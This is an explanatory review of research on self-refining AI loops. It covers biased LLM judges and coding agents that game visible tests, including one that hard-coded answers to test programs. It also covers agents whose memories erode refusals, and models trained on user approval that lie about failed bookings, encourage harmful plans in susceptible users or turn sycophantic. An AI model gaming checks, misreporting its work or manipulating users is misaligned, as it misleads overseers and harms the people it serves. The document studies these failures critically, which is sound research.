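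The bias is the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the texts. Scores could range from −25 for the worst possible translation to 0 for a perfect one. On translations from Yoruba, with a person supplying the true scores, the bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The person found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations.

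One sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which reverses the meaning, and scored its translation −11, the same as the human score. After two revisions, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes. GPT-4 scored this version 0, or perfect, while the human score was still −11. Automatic measures showed that the models' translations became more fluent, but the revisions did not improve accuracy, which was the purpose of the loop.

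A judge that overrates everybody's text could also produce these numbers. To separate self-preference from this general leniency, Xu and colleagues had models paraphrase translations from another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too harshly. After the models rewrote the translations in their own style, quality fell but their bias towards the text increased, so some of the preference seems to depend on style.

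Telling models to be fair may not reduce their self-preference much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports six experiments in which researchers told models to be neutral or unbiased when comparing options associated with themselves and with others. One experiment found slightly less bias, and the other five found no reduction. None of the six involved refinement loops.

### Side effects and reusable instructions

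In the essay and translation experiments, the score was a poor measure of the intended quality. A score can also measure one quality well but leave out another. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the essay experiment, had a model revise tweets to increase engagement. Both engagement and toxicity rose. Simulated readers supplied the judgements. Pan, He and colleagues distinguish this from their own result because toxicity was a second objective, so the tweets may really have become more engaging, as the score was meant to measure.

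The tweet loop revised outputs, but a loop can also revise the policy that produces them, for example by rewriting an agent's standing instructions. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect every later answer of the same kind, while a misleading explanation in one refinement loop may affect one answer. An agent can also carry a shortcut forward by storing it as a past success, which the next section covers.

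Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several such failures from months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one, a model rated code quality from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole list of criteria with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose without ratings, and the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. The references were closer to 3 than to the model's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty instructions.

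In another case, a revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

A test suite can miss much of what a program must do. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked combinations of features. For example, a visible test might check only that a database can join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the results and filter the groups.

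The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Almost all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they differed greatly on the hidden ones. Gaps were larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

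| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex, final version | 97% | 0% |
| C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first two rows show the clearest case of selection for error. Codex wrote a working but incomplete compiler of 7,900 lines, and later a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The outer search, a method called AIDE that three of the researchers had helped to develop, selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

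Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database is more typical. Each feature worked alone, but combinations failed because the program had no shared record of tables and columns. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the specification required the combinations, but the agent may have tried to build a complete database and failed. A gap between the visible score and the intended result shows that the score is misleading, but it doesn't show why the program fell short.

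The last row supports this caution. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that compiler under continuous human supervision, using a different test suite instead of SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs, an error that neither the people nor the agent had been testing for.

More search did not reliably close the gap. In several settings, the gap grew in later steps, as agents added fixes for particular visible tests without repairing the underlying design.

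### Asking the agent whether it is cheating

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier version of the research, which tested whether agents could catch the problem themselves. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps trying to improve code. The 43 tasks from KernelBench involved GPU kernels, small programs that perform a model's basic operations on graphics chips. The visible score was a kernel's speed when run alone, and the real result was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The ten tasks from ALE-Bench were scheduling, packing and similar problems. Their visible score came from a limited set of cases, and the real result came from the full hidden set.

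Across all configurations, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs improved the visible score without improving the real result. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with visible gains and the share with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

Some agents exploited the measurement, for example by turning off calculations that training needs, but not all of these runs involved a trick. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, so a genuine improvement can easily disappear in the noise. On ALE-Bench, an agent may have tuned its program to the visible cases, which is ordinary overfitting. The percentages are best read as the share of all runs, including those that found no apparent improvement, in which an apparent improvement would have misled someone who saw only the score.

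The researchers then added retrospection. At certain points, the model read the history of its changes and scores and assessed whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, its later instructions included a warning. The table gives the share of runs that showed a visible gain but no real gain.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
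| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score looked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench. Reviewing 15% of steps seemed to help while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, and with no obvious reason for the difference, that result may be chance. A lower rate also does not necessarily mean more real improvements, because the rate falls when an agent abandons a suspicious change and finds nothing better. The review gave the agent no new information about the real result, so the agent was in much the same position as the models that criticised their own answers without feedback.

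### Independent judges and held-out tests

An obvious solution is to get that information from another source, and some of the evidence for this is encouraging. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, a separate model marked the place, type and severity of each error, and the translations improved steadily. GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two rounds. But the separate model could see a correct translation, so its feedback was closer to an answer key than to an ordinary second opinion.

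Judges from different model families can make the same mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to produce answers to school mathematics problems that it would judge correct. Zhou made it answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, but accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. A panel that required all three judges to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

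This experiment changed the model's weights, but Zhou found the same pattern when choosing the best of several answers without training. The size of the problem depends on how often the model is right. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $u$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $v$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge then overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)u - av \;\le\; 1-a$$

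When a model's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by up to 80 points, and the actual overstatement was close to that. A model of the same size that could write out its reasoning began at 83.6% accuracy, and the gap between the judge's score and its actual accuracy after training was 8.6 points. A judge therefore has little room for this error when strong models work on problems they usually solve, but much more on difficult work, where people would most want an automatic judge.

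A judge that saw the proposed answer accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, even when told to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%, since it could then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Whether the judge worked independently of the proposed answer mattered more than which company had trained it. The method needs answers that can be matched exactly, though, so it doesn't suit essays, where two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. If the second judge is an agent that shares in the reward, it may also learn to accept unchecked work, as a later section discusses.

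Held-out tests have a similar limit. They reveal a gap while they stay outside the loop, but become part of the score if an agent uses them to improve. In SpecBench, adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9. The same change increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points and made little difference on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help when an agent could do the work but had no signal to do it, but not when the work is too hard for the agent.

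Wahi requires a proposed change to a prompt to pass fixed rules that no model can overrule, then a model's review, and then a test that the pass rate has not fallen. The system raises a warning if performance improves on the cases used for revision but not on held-out ones. The test sets also include cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating. This is one practitioner's report, with as few as 9 cases in a set and no controlled comparison, so it is better evidence of how loops fail than of how well these checks work. The report also describes a processing error that reversed some human reviewers' decisions in the reference answers. The optimiser then deleted correct rules from its instructions to match the reversed decisions.

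## Safety tests before and after an agent accumulates experience

A held-out test can show whether an agent has really improved at its task, but not how it now responds to requests it should refuse. To measure that, researchers give the agent a set of harmful requests, let it learn from ordinary work, and then give it the same requests again. The refusal rate is the share of requests the agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out.

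In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-evolution that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour nobody intended. The harm comes from the agent's routine learning, so it doesn't require an attacker or deliberately harmful training data. They looked for it in each part of an agent that can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

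### Weights, memory and workflow

Shao and colleagues tested the weights by examining models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves. In one such system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and then solves them. Every one of these self-trained models became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated Absolute-Zero's training on two small Qwen2.5 models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

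The change was clearest in a computer-use agent built on UI-TARS-7B. At first it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training on tasks built around its own failures, it followed such instructions and clicked on phishing links.

The memory and workflow experiments both used RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

| What changed | Model | Refused, before → after | Carried out, before → after |
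|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

In the memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked on software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified for three rounds and summarised its attempts as strategies. Without changing the agent's weights, the researchers added these strategies to its input and gave it the harmful requests. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but completed attacks rose by only 20. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor completed the attack.

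It helps to split the attack success rate $A$ into two parts:

$$A = w \times k$$

Here $w$ is the share of harmful requests that the agent does not refuse, and $k$ is the share of those that it completes. After the three rounds, SE-Agent's $w$ was 45.6% and its $k$ was about 45%. If an experiment reports only $A$, readers can't tell whether the agent has become more willing to do harm or just more capable of completing the requests it accepts.

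In the workflow experiment, $k$ hardly changed, from about 85% to 88%, so nearly all of the rise came from fewer refusals. A search method called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the agent's workflow on HumanEval's programming problems. In the best workflow, the model wrote three answers and then combined them or chose one. Although this procedure looks harmless, in one case the model had to choose between code that only printed messages and code that contacted an attacker's server, and it chose the code that contacted the server because it was more complete.

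The choosing step could have caused the sharp drop in refusals without the model becoming more willing to help. Suppose each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the choosing step always picks an answer that complies if there is one. The agent then refuses only when all three answers are refusals, which happens 4.8% of the time. That is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured, though the match may be partly luck, since a request that draws one refusal is likely to draw another.

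### Tools that agents make or import

Unlike the previous experiments, the tool experiments have no measurement from before the agent learned. In each of 25 cases, an agent first received a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, for which it might create a tool. It then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. About half of these failures came from a vulnerable tool, and the rest from unsafe use of a sound one.

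These rates are high, but an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes. Showing that reuse caused the failures would require a comparison group of agents that start the second task without the tool.

Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. It refused 69% when instructed to check for safety first, so most of its original failures came from not checking.

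### Shortcuts drawn from past success

A record of a past success can mislead an agent even when it contains nothing dangerous. A customer-service agent may notice that refunds earned high ratings and start offering refunds that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent puts what scored well before ahead of what the user or the business needs.

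The researchers wrote 40 test cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contains a history of actions with the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

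The failure rate of zero without memory is strong evidence that the histories caused these failures. The 71.8% failure rate is much less informative about agents in use, because the researchers wrote the histories to make a shortcut look attractive. A real memory would also contain complaints, declined refunds and patients who needed an ambulance, and the retrieval system might return those records instead.

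Shao and colleagues report similar results when agents built their own histories with simulated users. In one run, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was acting unsafely much more often. This shows that an agent can pick up such a shortcut by itself, though the simulated user had to reward the mistake, and each measurement of unsafe behavior used only ten test requests.

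The researchers told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This lowered the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases to 51.4%. It also raised SE-Agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut completed attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. SE-Agent was still much less safe than before it learned anything.

### Ordinary experience on the web and in the home

A later experiment in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the SpecBench authors) used memories that agents had written themselves while doing harmless tasks. It compared two memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks and then stays unchanged. ReasoningBank, described in an earlier section, keeps adding notes as the agent works.

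The web agents learned from WebArena's tasks, and the household agents from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then tested the web agents on the 100 harmful requests in BrowserART and the 657 in the web part of Agent-SafetyBench, and the household agents on the 269 dangerous instructions in SafeAgentBench. The table gives attack success rates before and after learning with Agent Workflow Memory.

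| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
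| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. The average increase was about 12 points on BrowserART, 8 in the home and 3 on Agent-SafetyBench. Chance could explain some of the smaller rises, but it is unlikely to explain all 21. The increases are far smaller than those in the 40 hand-written cases. The requests differ too much to compare the results directly, but the gap is a good reason not to use the 71.8% as a forecast.

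Zhao and colleagues followed a Qwen3-32B agent using ReasoningBank for more than 800 steps. The attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose early and stayed high, going from about 52% to more than 55%. Agents that retrieved more notes at a time also behaved less safely, although each note was harmless.

The researchers attribute this to a bias towards action. Harmless chores never give an agent a reason to stop, so it learns from them only how to finish them. A household agent asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet had a note from earlier work about activating key components such as lighting. It cited the note as a reason to light the candle first, and then planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. In another case, the agent used a note about following steps in sequence to plan how to open a cabinet and break a window.

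### Whether the content of memory causes the change

Notes also make the input longer, and long inputs can weaken a model's performance whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the notes with extra wording in the agent's general instructions, matching the notes' average length. The table shows attack success without notes, with ReasoningBank's notes, and with the extra wording.

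| Model | Web: none | Web: notes | Web: extra wording | Home: none | Home: notes | Home: extra wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

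On the web tasks, the notes raised attack success by about 12 points on average, while the extra wording raised it by 1 to 2 points. On the household tasks, the extra wording made almost no difference on average. Length alone therefore explains little of the decline in these tests. SE-Agent's 45-point loss has no comparable control, because Shao and colleagues compared an input only with and without strategies.

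In the example prompts that Zhao and colleagues print, the notes follow an instruction to discuss each one "and then take action". The printed control prompt has no such instruction, so some of the effect might come from the instruction rather than the notes.

Another of their experiments makes this less likely to be the main cause. They added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and varied whether the notes about those tasks described successful execution or refusals. Attack success kept rising when the notes described successful execution, but the rise largely disappeared when they described refusals. Both sets of notes came from the same memory system, so the difference is good evidence that the content of the notes matters.

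It is harder to tell whether the notes weaken refusal, because the results for these agents are attack success rates, which depend on both willingness and ability. Before learning, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the lowest rate in the home and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest. The smallest model seems unlikely to be the most cautious, so it may have failed to produce a usable plan more often.

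Human annotators found some direct evidence of this when they examined responses that went from safe to unsafe once the agent had notes. They marked the cases in which the notes had mainly repaired the format of the agent's answer. These made up at most 17% of the new failures on BrowserART, but between 18% and 39% in the household tests. The household results therefore overstate the loss of caution, although most of the new failures came from notes that encouraged the agent to act. The annotators looked only at responses that got worse, and some of those might have changed on a second run even without notes.

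### A trained habit that fades

Experience can also weaken a habit that training has just instilled. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking to write and run Python code on difficult problems. The training rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser extent, use of the code tool. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the agent up to five rounds of easy school mathematics before a hard problem.

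In each round, the agent chose between using the tool, for a deduction of 0.7 points, and reasoning without it, for a deduction of 0.2. It saw its past choices and rewards before choosing again. Easy problems did not need the tool, so the agent's record increasingly favoured reasoning without it. The table shows the results on 157 hard problems.

| Rounds of easy problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
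|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, after GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Accuracy, after GRPO | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| Tool use, original model | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Accuracy, original model | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% |

Five easy rounds reduced the trained model's tool use to below the original model's. This is strong evidence that a short history can override a trained preference. Accuracy also fell, from 59.2% to 45.2%, but that drop is harder to interpret.

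Han and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy partly to the agent abandoning its tool. But between one round and four, the trained model's tool use fell by almost half while its accuracy was 52.2% at both points. The experiment also doesn't control for the longer input, which alone could have made hard problems harder. Han and colleagues add that trained models end up less accurate than the original, but the final difference for the GRPO model is only eight problems, which could easily be chance.

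There is also some doubt about whether the agent made a mistake. If a correct answer is worth $R$ points, and the chance of a correct answer is $p_T$ with the tool and $p_D$ without it, the tool is worth its extra cost only when

$$p_T - p_D > \frac{0.7 - 0.2}{R}$$

The paper's main text sets $R$ at 5 for hard problems, so using the tool increases expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The prompt printed in the appendix offers only 1.2 points for a correct answer, so the tool would have to raise the chance by about 42 percentage points. An agent that read this prompt and skipped the tool may have been maximising its reward, as the prompt instructed.

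Solving a problem without code is harmless, so the result is about how reliable a trained habit is. A later section covers the same paper's experiments with groups of agents.

### Experience that keeps an agent cautious

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a model whose overall safety improved after it learned only from harmless tasks. But experience need not make agents less safe. The refusal notes held attack success down in all four models that Zhao and colleagues tested, and still did so when the memory also contained examples of harmful tasks being carried out.

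Agents with refusal notes also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. Mixing refusals with successful executions preserved more of the agents' usefulness but gave less protection. A better memory might record why the agent refused and which detail made the request dangerous, but the experiment compared only refusals, executions and mixtures of the two.

Chen and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey of safety in self-evolving agents, describe systems designed to store safety lessons. EchoSafe stores reflections that help a model judge whether a request is safe in its context, and ToolShield has an agent explore what its tools can do and store what it learns about their dangers. These systems show that memory can hold safety lessons as well as procedures, but they do not show that an agent doing harmless work will accumulate such lessons without being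 designed to.

The models in the before-and-after tests, which include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may start out safer, but a safer start would not show how much they change with experience. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of the harmful requests before it stored any strategies.

### Repair after a harmful memory forms

An operator can block an unsafe action, but the memory behind it may cause the same action again. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish stopping an event from repairing its stored cause. The instruction to treat memories as references doesn't change the memories themselves. Neither does a check that Chen and colleagues describe from PS-Bench, a benchmark on which truthful personal memories make harmful requests look legitimate. In this check, the model considers before answering whether memories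 are having that effect. The check lowered attack success by about 27% with GPT-4o-mini.

Deleting the memory may not be enough either. Suppose an agent stores a note that refunds earn high ratings, summarises it in a customer-service guide, and writes a script that issues refunds automatically. If the operator deletes only the note, the guide and the script remain. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack in which a stored skill remained after the deletion of the record it came from.

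For a full repair, the operator first suspends the memory and traces everything derived from it. Deleting the memory before this step could destroy the evidence needed to find the copies. The operator can then correct or remove each copy and repeat the situation that exposed the problem. The operator should also test the agent after it resumes learning, because the same work may lead it to write the same lesson again. Even a successful repair covers only the copies the operator finds.

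The survey's most direct evidence on repair comes from SafeEvolve, a system for agents that write their own skills. One part finds unsafe instructions in a skill and narrows or deletes them. Another tracks what happens when the agent uses each skill and retires those linked to unsafe outcomes. In tests with two skill-learning systems, the agents never retrieved a retired skill again. The tests did not establish whether all copies of the retired skills, and all later skills derived from them, were also gone.

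Prevention has stronger results, at least in narrow tests. When an agent condenses its memories, it can lose track of who said what and later mistake a remark from an untrusted source for an instruction from the user. In AuthMem-Bench, which tests for this error, labels recording each source's authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. The labels have to be in place when the agent stores a memory, so they do little for memories that have already lost their source.

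Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived copies or on testing agents after learning resumes. An operator can also erase the whole memory, including everything useful in it. A later section describes an experiment that did this to a pair of colluding agents.

When a model learns through changes to its weights, operators have no stored note to delete. Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to a model trained with Absolute-Zero. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, but was still below its level before self-training. An operator who kept a copy of the earlier weights could restore them, but would lose whatever the model had learned since.

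## Studies of agents and people adapting to each other

In the safety tests, agents learned from tasks that did not change in response to them. People adapt to an agent they work with, but most studies let only the person or the model adapt. In some, the model learns from people with fixed habits. In others, people change after using a model that doesn't learn from them.

### Learning from a person's edits

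People often correct an assistant's draft before they use it, and their corrections show what they wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that builds a memory from such corrections. Each entry pairs an embedding of a past document with a preference in words, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar past ones, merges their preferences into one description and adds it to the agent's instructions. If the user then changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores that description for the new document. Otherwise, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer. The user can read and correct the stored preferences.

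The measure of success is the total number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces. If $y_t$ is the agent's draft and $y'_t$ the edited version, the agent tries to minimise

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$$

GPT-4 wrote the drafts. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. The table gives total edits over 200 documents, averaged over three runs.

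| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, learned early and used for everything | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced edits by almost a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. Learning a single preference made summaries worse on average, because what suits a film review doesn't suit a news story for children. Like the desk-lamp note, CIPHER's descriptions of preferences often helped even when they were wrong. The version with the fewest email edits produced the description closest to the true preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

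Gao and colleagues also gave three people preferences to follow and had them edit summaries. They made about twice as many edits to CIPHER's summaries as to those from the agent that knew the preference. Neither they nor the simulated user could come to like the agent's style or get tired of correcting it. With real users, either change would reduce the number of edits, and the agent's score would improve as if it had learned.

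### Training on approval

A thumbs-up is easier to collect than an edit, but it shows only that the person liked the answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. Using other language models as the users, they repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

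In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or violence.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sound feedback and left only 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while treating the others properly. If $\epsilon$ is the share of susceptible users, the average approval is

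$$J = (1-\epsilon)\,R_{\text{others}} + \epsilon\,R_{\text{susceptible}}$$

A model that can tell the groups apart can behave differently towards each, so it maximises $J$ by maximising both terms separately, however small $\epsilon$ is. If it had to treat everyone alike, with 2% of users susceptible, harmful encouragement would raise $J$ only if it gained more than 49 times as much approval from each susceptible user as it lost from each other user. The model could identify susceptible users from their backgrounds, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that description.

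Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little or no change in the trained models. Adding safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

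The simulation can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the users' reactions. The users also never learned from experience, so only the model adapted. A traveller who arrived at the airport without a ticket would probably rate the next "successful" booking differently. Conversations in the main experiments lasted at most two rounds, which left little time for that kind of correction.

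OpenAI reported a milder case with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and the next day began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

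The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

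This pattern is what one would expect from Williams and colleagues' experiment. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the effect of each change separately, so the ratings may have been a small part of the cause. OpenAI described how the model changed but gave no measurements of whether its users changed.

### Long conversations and stored profiles

A model can also become more agreeable without further training, because of information about the user in its context. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.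 GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

The table shows the sycophancy rate without any context, and how many percentage points it changed when the model could read a student's conversations or a profile based on them.

| Model | No context | Conversations | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
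| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of their effect. Part of the conversations' effect came from the longer input alone. Unrelated conversations of the same length, with no information about the student, raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

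Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely the model's political explanations matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself, but the explanations matched more closely when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. The students did not see the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to more agreement.

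In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from past conversations. In each simulated conversation, a user expressed a mistaken belief, and the model later answered a question for which that belief implied a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model switched to that wrong answer, out of those it answered correctly without any history.

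| Input to GPT-5.2 | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mem0 raised the rate from 1.6% to 40.2%. The main reason seems to be that the notes include the user's claim but leave out the assistant's objection to it. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had objected. The rate fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the correction. Notes about correct beliefs were just as influential, correcting 72% to 87% of the moral answers the model had first got wrong.

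These results are consistent with GPT 5.1's stability in the student experiment. A student's profile covered two weeks of homework, recipes and other everyday questions, while Bensal and colleagues planted a mistaken belief about the exact question that followed. Their rates therefore measure how a memory system handles a relevant mistake, not how often users' memories contain one. Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, also tested their own fixes. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation and storing a summary of the exchange both reduced sycophancy.

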